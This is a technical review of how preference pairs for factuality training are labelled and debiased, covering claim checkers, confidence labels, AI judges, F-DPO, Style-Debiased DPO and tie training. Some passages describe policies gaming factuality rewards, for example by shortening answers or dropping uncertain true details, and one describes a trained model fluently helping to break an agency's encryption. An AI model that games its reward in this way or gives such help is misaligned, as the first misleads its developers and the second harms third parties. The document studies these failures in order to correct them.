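Checking FactTune's 2,960 biographies by hand would have taken about 444 hours at nine minutes each and cost nearly $12,000 at $4 each. Automatic checking is not always much cheaper. Song and colleagues paid $1,038, or about $2.60 per response, to run VeriScore on 400 responses with OpenAI's models. They then fine-tuned small open models to do the same work at far lower cost.

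Speed has improved more. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per response because it processes sentences largely one at a time. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a version that takes under five seconds. It extracts claims from all sentences at once, runs the searches in parallel and judges the claims in batches, using many copies of Llama-3.3-70B. At those speeds, 2,960 biographies would take about 99 hours with the original and about four with the new version. *VeriFastScore* (2025) instead saves time by training a small model that, according to *ElementCheck* (2026), extracts and judges all the claims in roughly one pass once it has the evidence.

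The faster version made it possible to score responses during online reinforcement learning. Scores for a fixed preference dataset aren't needed immediately, so the extra speed mainly lets a developer check more responses per prompt, or check each response twice and drop the pairs whose order changes between checks.

### People with sources

Developers can also help human raters by showing them the evidence. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and attached the passages it found to its answers, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with verbatim quotations. Raters could compare an answer with its sources without searching for them. But the model that wrote the answer also picked the sources, so a rater can confirm that a quotation supports a claim without learning that the source is unreliable or that better sources disagree.

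Later projects separate identifying claims from checking them, and ask people about individual claims. Min and colleagues had one group of freelancers correct a model's list of atomic claims and another check each claim against Wikipedia. Two people labelled a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which system wrote the biography. Agreement seems to be lower outside biographies and Wikipedia. Song's three annotators, who judged claims on many topics from search results, all agreed on 82% of 50 claims. The two researchers in Amatya's audit agreed on 78% of theirs, or 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. Both judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims.

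*VetScore* keeps such disagreement in the label by averaging the annotators' yes-or-no judgments into a number between 0 and 1. It also collects a rating of how much harm a claim could do. A preference dataset could use both numbers, for example to make a wrong drug dose count more than a wrong date.

### Web-connected graders at OpenAI

OpenAI uses a similar pipeline to evaluate its own models. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a model with web access looked for major and minor errors in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI reported errors in 4.5% of claims from gpt-5-thinking, compared with 12.7% from the older o3. The newer model also made slightly fewer correct claims per response, 7.2 compared with 7.7.

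To validate the grader, people independently judged the claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, given how many errors raters miss, but the card doesn't include the number of disagreements inspected or the share of claims that were false. Without that share, we can't tell whether 75% agreement is good or poor. If 10% of claims are false, a grader that approves everything agrees with a perfect checker 90% of the time.

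The card also describes a grader for questions from two public benchmarks, and it avoids some of the problems above. The model o3 first lists the claims relevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 then check them in groups of ten. They see the original prompt and response, so a claim doesn't lose its context, and they can browse the web instead of relying on snippets. They can mark a claim as true, false or unsure.

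OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) applies a web-connected grader to harder prompts. Some come from conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and others are difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The grader found roughly 60% fewer errors in responses from GPT-5.6 Sol than in those from GPT-5.5 Instant. The card gives no new figure for how often the grader agrees with people, and a 2025 check on ordinary prompts doesn't show that a grader is reliable on hard legal questions in 2026. Both cards present the graders as evaluation tools, and neither says whether they also label training data.

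### Claims that evidence cannot settle

Even a perfect checker can find the evidence for a claim inconclusive. Song's annotators judged 320 claims from GPT-4's responses against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", so most of the claims that count against a response have not been shown to be false.

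Some claims are hard to verify because they are obscure, like the statement that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which no search result confirmed or denied. Others depend on missing context, such as one that refers only to "a systematic review" of nicotine research. A third example from Song is the claim that Chuck Norris's karate victories "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the victories and the reputation, but can't easily confirm that one solidified the other.

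A fixed copy of a source doesn't cover later events. Lin and colleagues used Wikipedia as it stood in December 2021, so a true statement about 2023 would have lowered a response's score. Sources also sometimes contradict themselves. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page that listed one award for a film producer in a table and "various" awards in the text. They designed FActScore for undisputed facts and a source that doesn't contradict itself, so it suits most biographies but not topics like the causes of a war.

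How a developer treats unsettled claims can reverse a label. Suppose response A has 10 supported claims and 10 unsettled ones, while response B has 12 supported, 6 contradicted and 2 unsettled. If unsettled claims count as unsupported, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.60, so B is chosen despite its six known errors. If the developer leaves unsettled claims out, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.67, so A is chosen.

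Leaving them out is also risky, because made-up claims then go unpenalized when no source contradicts them. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography that said the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities, which his Wikipedia page doesn't mention. A policy trained on such labels could learn that vague or obscure inventions aren't penalized. A developer can compute the scores both ways and keep only the pairs whose responses rank in the same order each time. Pairs like A and B would then be dropped or sent to a person who can search further.

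## Can the labels come from a model's own confidence or from an AI judge?

Checking claims against evidence takes money, time and a source that covers the topic. Two cheaper labelling methods need no source. The first uses a model's confidence, since its repeated answers to a question tend to agree when it has learned the fact and vary when it hasn't. The second has a strong model judge from memory which response is more accurate. Both depend on what a model has learned, so its errors can produce wrong labels.

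### Confidence in place of evidence

Tian and colleagues built a second version of FactTune that needs no reference texts. GPT-3.5 splits a response into atomic claims, as before, and each claim then goes through four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question that tests the same fact.
2. A language model answers the question 20 times.
3. A program groups the answers that use the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the".
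4. The share of answers in the largest group becomes the claim's score.

A response's score is the average over its claims, and the pairing works as it did with evidence.

The question should make clear what kind of answer is expected. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" should become "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" If the question were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", half the answers might be "basketball", and the score would fall even if every answer that named an instrument said "the cello".

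Suppose a biography says that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951. The model is asked "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?" 20 times and answers 1955 eleven times, 1951 five times, 1954 three times and 1956 once. The claim's score is the share of the most common answer, 11/20 or 0.55, even though that answer contradicts the claim. A biography with the correct year, 1955, would prompt the same question and, apart from sampling noise, get the same score. The score therefore measures how sure the model is about Ma's birth year, not whether the biography gets it right, so the policy mostly learns from such labels which facts to mention.

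The table shows the average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per response, as counted by FActScore.

| Policy and task | Before DPO | Confidence labels | Evidence labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B, biographies | 13.78 / 12.16 | 10.59 / 2.94 | 14.81 / 3.75 |
| Llama-1 7B, medical | 10.75 / 6.31 | 12.31 / 6.88 | 10.88 / 4.50 |
| Llama-2 7B, biographies | 12.19 / 5.19 | 11.31 / 2.06 | 17.06 / 2.00 |
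| Llama-2 7B, medical | 11.75 / 6.75 | 11.41 / 4.80 | 12.53 / 3.47 |

In the Llama-2 biographies, training on either kind of label removed about 60% of the errors. But the policy trained on confidence labels stated 11.31 correct facts per biography, slightly fewer than before training, while the policy trained on evidence labels stated 17.06. The comparison favours the evidence labels somewhat, because FActScore both produced them and graded the results. The confidence scores also came from Llama-1, so the Llama-2 policies learned from another model's confidence.

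Averaging confidence can discourage detail. Suppose a biography makes four claims with an average confidence of 0.80, and three of them are supported. Adding a true claim with a confidence of 0.55 lowers the average confidence to 0.75 but raises factual precision from 0.75 to 0.80. The policy can therefore score higher by leaving out details that are correct but uncertain. This doesn't always happen, since the Llama-1 medical answers had more correct claims as well as more errors.

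In one of the design tests, grouping the answers with GPT-3.5 instead of matching their words lowered the precision of the trained policy's biographies from 84.0% to 79.4%. Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching always errs in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 errs in both. A constant bias largely cancels when two responses are compared, but random mistakes can reverse the label.

### Agreement across whole responses

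Asking 20 questions about every claim takes a lot of compute. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru et al., 2025) introduces ACPO, which compares the policy's responses with each other instead. ACPO samples 30 responses to a prompt, treats each sentence as a claim, and uses a small embedding model to cluster sentences with similar meanings. A response gains one point for each sentence in a cluster of at least two and loses one point for each sentence that stands alone. The responses with the highest and lowest totals form the preference pair.

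A response with eight sentences, six of which have a match elsewhere, scores 6 − 2 = 4. Unlike FactTune's score, this one depends on what the response says, since a sentence that gives an unusual birthplace may have no match. But two sentences that differ only in a date may be in the same cluster, and then the one with the wrong date also adds a point.

Scoring takes 3.3 seconds per prompt, compared with 1,376 seconds when GPT-4 extracts and verifies the claims. Chen and colleagues compared ACPO with FactAlign, a method that trains on claims checked against Wikipedia. The table shows factual precision, with the number of claims per response in brackets. LongFact covers many topics.

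| Model and test | Original | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, LongFact | 79.8% (121.2) | 83.3% (119.9) | 82.1% (143.8) |
| Llama-3 8B, biographies | 55.9% (61.0) | 57.1% (56.7) | 58.0% (68.0) |
| Phi-3 Mini, LongFact | 78.0% (90.2) | 81.2% (113.8) | 84.6% (70.7) |
| Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 41.7% (88.4) | 47.1% (100.9) | 51.8% (67.1) |

ACPO's precision averaged 1.95 points higher than FactAlign's, even though FactAlign had trained on labels from FActScore, which also graded the results. ACPO produced more claims than FactAlign with Llama-3 but far fewer with Phi-3. Multiplying precision by the number of claims gives roughly 35 supported claims per Phi-3 biography for ACPO, compared with 48 for FactAlign and 37 for the original model. ACPO therefore raised Phi-3's precision by reducing the number of false claims, without increasing the number of true ones.

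The difference between the models probably comes from how often they repeat themselves. For every cluster that counted as consistent, Phi-3 produced three that didn't, and Llama-3 produced 1.8. Each unmatched sentence lowers a response's score by one point, so the chosen Phi-3 responses tended to be shorter. Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain, because when the researchers marked the shortest Phi-3 response as chosen, precision on biographies was 42.8%, barely above the original model's.

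A model's answers can become more consistent but less accurate, so a developer who tracks only consistency could mistake a decline for an improvement. A second round of ACPO raised Phi-3's average consistency score on biographies from 1.27 to 2.30, but precision fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting.

### Asking the model whether a claim is true

A model can also judge its own claims directly. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) show the model a question and a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. Each claim's score is the probability the model gives to "true", and the response's score is the average over all its claims. The claims "born in 1951" and "born in 1955" can therefore get different scores, which FactTune's method doesn't allow.

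Llama-2 7B was overconfident at this task, so the researchers first trained it to judge better. They sampled its answers to tens of thousands of questions, compared them with the correct answers, and trained it to output "true" or "false" accordingly. This step adds outside information, so the labels no longer come only from the model's original confidence.

| Llama-2 7B, biographies | Correct claims | Errors | FActScore |
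|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.84 | 12.65 | 40.5 |
| FactTune, confidence labels | 12.64 | 16.16 | 42.7 |
| Self-evaluation | 8.46 | 11.17 | 42.7 |
| Self-evaluation after training to judge | 12.12 | 14.44 | 46.5 |

Self-evaluation did no better than FactTune's confidence labels without the extra training. With that training, the FActScore rose by six points, but each biography contained more errors in total than before. FactTune's confidence labels made biographies longer here but shorter in the original experiments, possibly because Zhang and colleagues used far fewer training prompts.

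Methods from 2026 tend to combine confidence with a separate measure of correctness. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model states its confidence in each claim, and the first stage of preference training calibrates these confidences. A later stage rewards correct claims but ignores the tokens that express confidence, so the model can't increase its reward by sounding surer. *FAITH* (2026) rewards both correctness and agreement with the model's own uncertainty, and adds a second model that corrects answers using Wikipedia.

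Rewarding confidence by itself is risky. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains judges on their own consistency. When the researchers added a reward for confidence in individual tokens, the judge drifted towards output that was confident, repetitive and wrong.

### When the model is sure and wrong

The main objection to confidence labels is that they don't distinguish confident misconceptions from knowledge. Suppose a policy names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 19 of 20 responses and Canberra in the other. The table shows how each method would score the two claims, using invented probabilities for self-evaluation.

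| Method | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune's confidence score | 0.95 | 0.95 | Neither, apart from sampling noise |
| ACPO | +1 | −1 | Sydney |
| Self-evaluation | 0.95 | 0.05 | Sydney |
| Evidence | 0 | 1 | Canberra |

ACPO and self-evaluation would train the policy away from its one correct answer, and the next round of labels would favour Sydney more strongly. FactTune's score does less damage here but can't correct the mistake either. All three work better when the model is guessing. If 20 answers about an obscure botanist name 15 different birthplaces, a low score is appropriate whichever town the biography mentions.

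Models are fairly well calibrated, so most of their confident claims are true, which helps explain why confidence labels removed more than half of the errors in FactTune's biographies. But calibration describes a group of claims. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 claims, about 100 of them are false, and the score can't separate those from the other 900.

How well confidence works therefore depends on the kind of question. Zhang and colleagues measured how often Llama-2 7B gave a correct answer a higher probability of being true than a randomly chosen wrong one. It did so 79.8% of the time on a test of common sense but, as the objection predicts, only 51.3% of the time on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, which is barely above chance. Training the model to judge raised the TruthfulQA figure only to 59.0%.

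Another reply is to use outside checks where the model is unsure. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a checker that groups related claims and rates its confidence in each claim. If any claim in a group has medium or low confidence, the checker searches the web for that group. Otherwise, it judges the claims from memory. It needed about three searches per response, compared with 16 to 107 for older pipelines.

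Searching less often lets some confident mistakes through. With Qwen3-8B as the checker, verdicts on high-confidence claims were right 85.1% of the time, so about one in seven was wrong, usually without a search that might have caught the error. Verdicts on medium-confidence claims were the least accurate, at 67.3%, even though those claims triggered searches. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a page that mentions both years is easy to misread.

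A developer who looks up evidence only for uncertain claims also won't learn how many high-confidence claims are false. Checking a random sample of the high-confidence claims would give an estimate and show which topics need evidence for every claim.

### An AI judge that labels from memory

A stronger model has more knowledge than a small policy, but it can still be wrong, and style can influence its judgments. The paper that introduced DPO (2023) used GPT-4 to compare responses, and its appendix includes one such error. For the prompt "what is 7 plus 2", one response gave the correct answer, nine, and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The other response was "11". GPT-4 chose "11" and described it as direct and accurate. The human preference dataset that supplied the prompt also listed "11" as the chosen response, so a developer who used GPT-4 to check that label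 would have confirmed the mistake.

Current models still accept many unsupported claims when they judge from memory. The table shows results from *EAVer* on FaStFact-Bench, a set of responses with human-annotated claims. Macro-F1 averages a judge's performance on supported and unsupported claims, so a judge that approves every claim gets a low score.

| Judge | Web search | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
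|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 89.7% | 54.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 61.5% | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 42.1% | 72.2 |
| SAFE | Yes | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | Yes | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore | Yes | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer, trained from Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.9% | 74.1 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42.1% of the unsupported claims, though some of those may be true claims for which the annotators found no support. It still scored higher overall than the older search pipelines, so search does not guarantee a better judge. The pipelines did worse partly because they split responses into claims that often didn't match the annotators' lists. On a second test, drawn from VeriFastScore's data, Opus accepted 68.8% of the unsupported claims and EAVer accepted 41.6%, but EAVer had trained on similar data.

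These figures concern single claims, but a preference label requires comparing two responses. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write two long factual responses to each prompt, then inserted errors into one by hand. GPT-4o picked the accurate response 63% of the time when the prompt only asked for the better text, and 81% of the time with a search tool based on SAFE. When a longer prompt instructed the judge to write its own answer first, accuracy was 78% without search and 80% with it. Human annotators without special expertise were right 77% of the time, excluding ties.

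A better prompt therefore gave most of the benefit of search at much lower cost. That may not hold for a policy's natural mistakes, which are harder to detect than inserted ones. Writing its own answer first helps a judge only if that answer is correct. A judge prone to the same error as the policy will repeat the error and then mark the policy's answer as correct.

Once a claim goes beyond what the judge knows, evidence matters more than the choice of judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges the same texts with and without the source documents. The judges' balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance, was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. In each condition, the judges differed by at most 2.2 points, although the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The study tested faithfulness to the source,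 and judges can do better from memory on well-known facts.

Irrelevant evidence can be worse than none. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the source with a plausible but unrelated document of the same length, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Something similar may have happened in *CaseFacts* (2026), which tested a model on claims about US Supreme Court decisions. The model was right 60.0% of the time from memory and 57.4% with web search, which often returned only loosely relevant cases.

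A developer whose judge makes mistakes should therefore find out what causes them before paying for more searches. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates failures to retrieve the deciding passage from failures to read it correctly. One way to tell them apart is to give the judge the right passages for a small set of hand-checked claims. If it still misjudges those claims, another search won't help.

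### When the labeller also grades the result

If the same judge labels the training data and grades the test, the test won't reveal the judge's mistakes. Suppose the test has 100 questions and the judge is wrong about 10 of them. Before training, the policy answers 75 of the other 90 correctly. On the 10 the judge gets wrong, it gives the true answer to five and the judge's false answer to five. After training on the judge's labels, it answers 85 of the 90 correctly and gives the judge's false answer to all 10. The score the judge assigns rises from 80 to 95, while the number of correct answers rises only from 80 to 85.

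| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are true | 80 | 85 | +5 |
| Answers the judge approves | 80 | 95 | +15 |

The policy did improve, but the judge's score shows three times the actual gain. If the policy had learned only the misconceptions, the judge would have counted five more correct answers when there were actually five fewer. A larger test set wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge would make the same mistakes on it.

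This concern applies to the experiments of Chaduvula and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini both to label the training pairs and to score the trained models. They also tested the models on TruthfulQA, which has fixed answers. Qwen2.5-14B ranked the correct option first on 58.5% of those questions, up from 50.0%, so the improvement wasn't limited to GPT-4o-mini's scores.

Checking against a new source of evidence offers more protection than using a different model as the grader, because models trained on similar text can share misconceptions. The human recheck of FactTune guarded against mistakes by the automatic checker, but it relied on the same Wikipedia articles, so an error or omission in an article could have affected both the labels and the grades.

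Amatya and colleagues show that grading models with a training reward can give different results from independent tests. They used the rewards from several factuality methods to score the responses of all the trained models. The rewards from FAITH and another method, KnowRL, both scored FLAME's responses higher than the original model's, but none of the benchmarks did. FAITH's reward favoured shorter responses.

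The cheapest safeguard is to set aside a few hundred prompts before labelling begins and have people check the responses against sources that the labelling process never uses. The same people can also check a sample of the preference pairs, focusing on those where the judge was most confident, because a shared misconception is most likely to go unnoticed there.

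## How can a pair be kept from teaching style, length or false claims along with accuracy?

Even when a label correctly identifies the more accurate response, training also acts on every other difference between the two. The most familiar difference is length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer response is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs in several open preference datasets. Labels based on factual precision tend to favour the shorter response instead, because each extra claim could be wrong. A policy trained on these labels can raise its precision by writing less, without getting better at telling its true claims from its false ones.

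### Matching the two responses

The simplest remedy is to pair only responses that are already alike. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* keeps a pair only if the responses' lengths differ by at most about 10%, because accurate responses tend to be shorter. In *FLAME*, Lin and colleagues scored each response for how well it followed the instruction and dropped pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5.

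Matching can be expensive. Here are four invented responses to one prompt:

| Response | Words | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 210 | 0.90 |
| B | 300 | 0.80 |
| C | 320 | 0.65 |
| D | 440 | 0.40 |

Only B and C are within 10% of each other in length, so the prompt yields a pair with a gap of 0.15 instead of 0.50. Pairs with narrower gaps are more likely to be mislabeled, as the earlier calculation with VeriScore's error rates showed, so length matching adds some label noise while removing some length bias.

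Matching responses by length also changes which prompts stay in the dataset. For an obscure person, a policy may write either a short, cautious biography or a long, invented one. No accurate biography can then be paired with an inaccurate one of the same length, so the prompt is dropped, even though the policy badly needs correcting on this subject. Matching also removes only the differences that the developer thought to measure. Two 300-word responses can still differ in how much they hedge or whether they use lists.

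The first training step responds to the average difference across the dataset, so pairs don't have to be matched individually. A developer could keep a pair whose accurate response is 100 words shorter if another pair's accurate response is 100 words longer. This keeps pairs that strict matching would discard, but long accurate responses may be scarce. The analysis by Moya and colleagues also implies that, even when the average difference is zero, training can still give weight to length if the length difference rises or falls with the size of the accuracy gap.

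### Swapping labels and adding a margin

F-DPO, the method of Chaduvula and colleagues, repairs pairs instead of dropping them. After the label swap described earlier, it adds a margin to the DPO loss. Write $m=\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)$ for the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities, and let $d=1$ if only the chosen response is factual and $d=0$ if both or neither are. The loss for a pair is

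$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda d)\big)$$

with $\lambda=100$ in the main experiments. Differentiating with respect to $m$ shows how hard the pair pushes:

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-\lambda d)\big)\Big]=\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(\lambda d-m)\big)$$

Without the margin, the factor after $\beta$ starts at one half and shrinks as the gap widens, but the margin keeps it near one until the gap approaches $\lambda$. The paper doesn't report $\beta$, so the table uses 0.1, a common choice.

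| Widening of the gap, $m$ | Factor when $d=0$ | Factor when $d=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

At the first step, the margin can at most double a pair's influence. The 20,000 pairs with a factual difference are 44% of the dataset, and doubling their influence gives them about 62% of the total weight. The effect is larger later in training, when the other pairs contribute almost no gradient and these still do. But the factor multiplies a pair's whole gradient, including the part due to style. If the true responses in those 20,000 pairs are also plainer, F-DPO also trains the model more strongly to write plainly.

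Chaduvula and colleagues tested each half of the method separately on five of their seven models. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | DPO | Swap only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
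| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | – | – | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | – | – | 11.6 |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse. F-DPO beat it on all seven, although Gemma-2-2B still ended below its own starting point.

The margin may work so well alone because it in effect deletes the thousands of pairs that still have the false response marked as chosen. If the formula applies unchanged to those pairs, $d$ is $-1$ and the factor starts at $\sigma(-10)$, or about 0.00005. Swapping turns the pairs into useful examples instead.

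It is harder to tell how much of the gain is accuracy. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, though its scores correlated at 0.8 with human scores on a sample. The labelling prompt tells the judge to fail any response that is vague, incomplete or missing critical facts, so a "factual" label partly rewards completeness. The factuality scores also reflected more than accuracy. In one published example, the model trained with ordinary DPO gave a fluent reply to a request for help in breaking an agency's encryption. The grader gave that reply 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal actions, and gave the F-DPO model's refusal a 9.

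On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, the gains nearly disappear. The share of low-scoring answers from Qwen3-8B, which improved most on the held-out pairs, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Most of the models already scored well, so they had little room to improve, but a model that had become more accurate in general should not have got worse.

### Cancelling the style signal

F-DPO doesn't change a pair when both responses are true. Yamamoto and Kawahara marked reference answers as chosen over the model's own in their reading-comprehension data, and both answers are true in about two thirds of those pairs. One question is about how the last man alive reacts to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. The reference answer is 76 words long and the model's is 116. DPO still lowers the probability of the model's answer, even though both answers pick the right option.

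Their remedy, Style-Debiased DPO, uses these pairs to counteract style bias. A judge model first labels each rejected answer as factually right or wrong. The method leaves the pair unchanged if the rejected answer is wrong. If that answer is right, the method swaps the two responses, so the model's own correct answer becomes the chosen one, and gives the pair a weight $w$.

The weight follows from one assumption, that the style part of the training signal is the same, $s$, in every pair. Suppose there are $N$ pairs and a share $p$ of them have a wrong rejected answer. The total style signal is zero when

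$$pN\,s-w\,(1-p)N\,s=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The paper illustrates this with five pairs, of which two differ in fact and three only in style. Here $p=0.4$, so $w=0.4/0.6=2/3$.

| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Total style signal | Total factual signal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them (ordinary DPO) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Drop them | 2 | 2 |
| Swap them, with weight 2/3 | 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 | 2 |

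Dropping the style-only pairs helps, but the pairs that remain still favour the style of the reference answers. Only an opposing push removes that.

For the reading test, Yamamoto and Kawahara trained Llama-3-8B on synthetic text about 265 articles, then on 52,582 pairs. The model answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions from memory. The table gives the highest accuracy at any checkpoint and the accuracy at the end of training.

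| Preference training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.21% | – |
| DPO, original settings | 52.77% | 47.01% |
| DPO, half the learning rate | 56.01% | 54.64% |
| Length-corrected DPO, half the learning rate | 57.32% | 57.32% |
| Style-Debiased DPO, original learning rate | 56.61% | 50.56% |
| Style-Debiased DPO, half the learning rate | 59.17% | 57.98% |

The six-point difference between 52.77% and 59.17% reflects both the correction and a change in learning rate. At equal learning rates, the correction adds three to four points. Some of DPO's drop in score at the original settings also came from formatting, since many of its responses no longer contained an answer in the required form. SamPO, a length-corrected version of DPO that counts the same number of tokens from each response, recovered about a third of the gain. Length was therefore part of the problem, and other features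 of style probably were too.

The results on updating facts are stronger. Each of the 8,819 cases has an old fact and a new one, such as the footballer Brian Kidd playing for Manchester United until 1974 and then for Arsenal. The questions cover both periods. The table shows the share of correct answers from three models, after training on the documents and then after each kind of preference training.

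| Model | Rejected answers already correct | Documents only | DPO | Style-Debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 26.6% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

DPO did almost no harm when most rejected answers were wrong, but a great deal when most were right. This is what we would expect if the damage comes from penalizing correct answers, though the comparison covers only three models, which also differ in other ways.

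### Does the cancellation hold?

The assumption that the pairs share one style gap can easily fail. Half of the reading pairs were multiple-choice and half were free text. Rejected answers were on average 74 words longer than chosen ones in the multiple-choice pairs and 181 words longer in the free-text pairs. A single weight worked because both formats happened to have almost the same share of wrong answers, 33.4% and 33.6%.

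Suppose one format has 100 pairs with a style gap of 1, and the rejected answer is wrong in 50 of them. Another format has 100 pairs with a gap of 3, and the rejected answer is wrong in 10. The pooled share of wrong rejected answers is 0.3, so $w\approx0.43$. The first format then contributes $50-0.43\times50\approx29$ units of style, and the second contributes $3\times(10-0.43\times90)\approx-86$. The total is about −57, so training favours the style of the rejected answers. Computing the weight separately for each format (1 for the first, 1/9 for the second) brings both contributions to zero.

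The guarantee also covers only the first training step, and there is direct evidence that the balance did not last. During preference training, the model moved far towards the wordy style of the rejected answers. Its answers to the reading questions averaged 28 words before this training, 200 at the best checkpoint and 382 at the end, when 14% of responses reached the length limit, typically repeating a sentence.

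So the gain may itself be an effect of style. The model had been skipping the reasoning it was prompted to give before its answer. Style-Debiased DPO brought that reasoning back, which may help a model recall a story. Yamamoto and Kawahara describe the longer reasoning as a way to access stored knowledge. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma4-E2B's answers about updated facts averaged 10 words before and after, while accuracy rose by 23 points.

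The reported figures also overstate the method's benefit because they come from the best checkpoint. Over three runs of the reading experiment, the best checkpoints averaged 58.55% and the final ones 56.83%. One run finished below its starting score of 56.21%. Training on all the data and using the final checkpoint would have gained about 0.6 points on average. The fact-updating experiments showed much larger gains, but each was run only once, so the variation in those figures is unknown.

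The results also depend on what the judge can see. In the multiple-choice pairs, it marked 11% of the rejected answers wrong when it saw only the two answers, and 33% when it also had the source article. Judging without the article would therefore have swapped roughly a fifth of the pairs in the wrong direction, turning answers the judge marked wrong with the article into chosen responses. F-DPO runs a similar risk, but a missed error there usually leaves a bad pair unchanged, while here it creates one.

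### Teaching indifference to style

Tie training, the remedy that Moya and colleagues propose, also uses pairs of equally good responses, but it assigns their labels at random. "Canberra" would beat "The capital of Australia is Canberra" half the time and lose half the time. If $m$ now stands for the policy's scaled preference for the first response over the second, the average loss on such a tie is

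$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],\qquad\text{with slope}\quad\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$$

The slope is zero when the policy favors neither response and grows as it comes to favor either one. Ties therefore have no effect on average at the first step, but afterwards they counteract a growing preference for either response. Style-Debiased DPO cancels the style signal at the first step but doesn't guarantee that it stays cancelled.

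Ties slow the learning of style but don't stop it. Yamamoto and Kawahara restate the formula for the simplified policy that Moya and colleagues analyze. Under that formula, if style and accuracy are uncorrelated and style differences are as large in the ties as elsewhere, making half the dataset ties halves the weight on style and leaves the weight on accuracy unchanged. Random labels have the advantage of not needing a shared style gap, but no experiment has yet compared the two approaches directly.

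Ties are more useful when the policy strongly prefers one side, because training can then correct that preference. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a policy on the ordinary pairs, then keep the candidate ties on which its preference is strongest. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with two artificial tasks. In one, the better of two hotels depended on price, distance and star rating, while seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, usually favored the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. The policy chose correctly 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ones. In the other task, the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis, and the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

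With the hotels, the experimenters can easily build a perfect tie because they know which details are irrelevant. For factual text, the natural way to build a tie is to paraphrase a response, but a paraphrase can lose a date or soften a claim. Two responses can also look tied because the checker missed an error in one of them. A reply in the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the original paper, concedes that if the only available test of equality is a careful-looking proxy, tie training can't take a policy beyond that proxy, though it can still reduce reliance on cruder signals. Ties can therefore weaken a preference for confident prose, but not a preference for falsehoods that the checker accepts.

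### Reweighting the pairs that already exist

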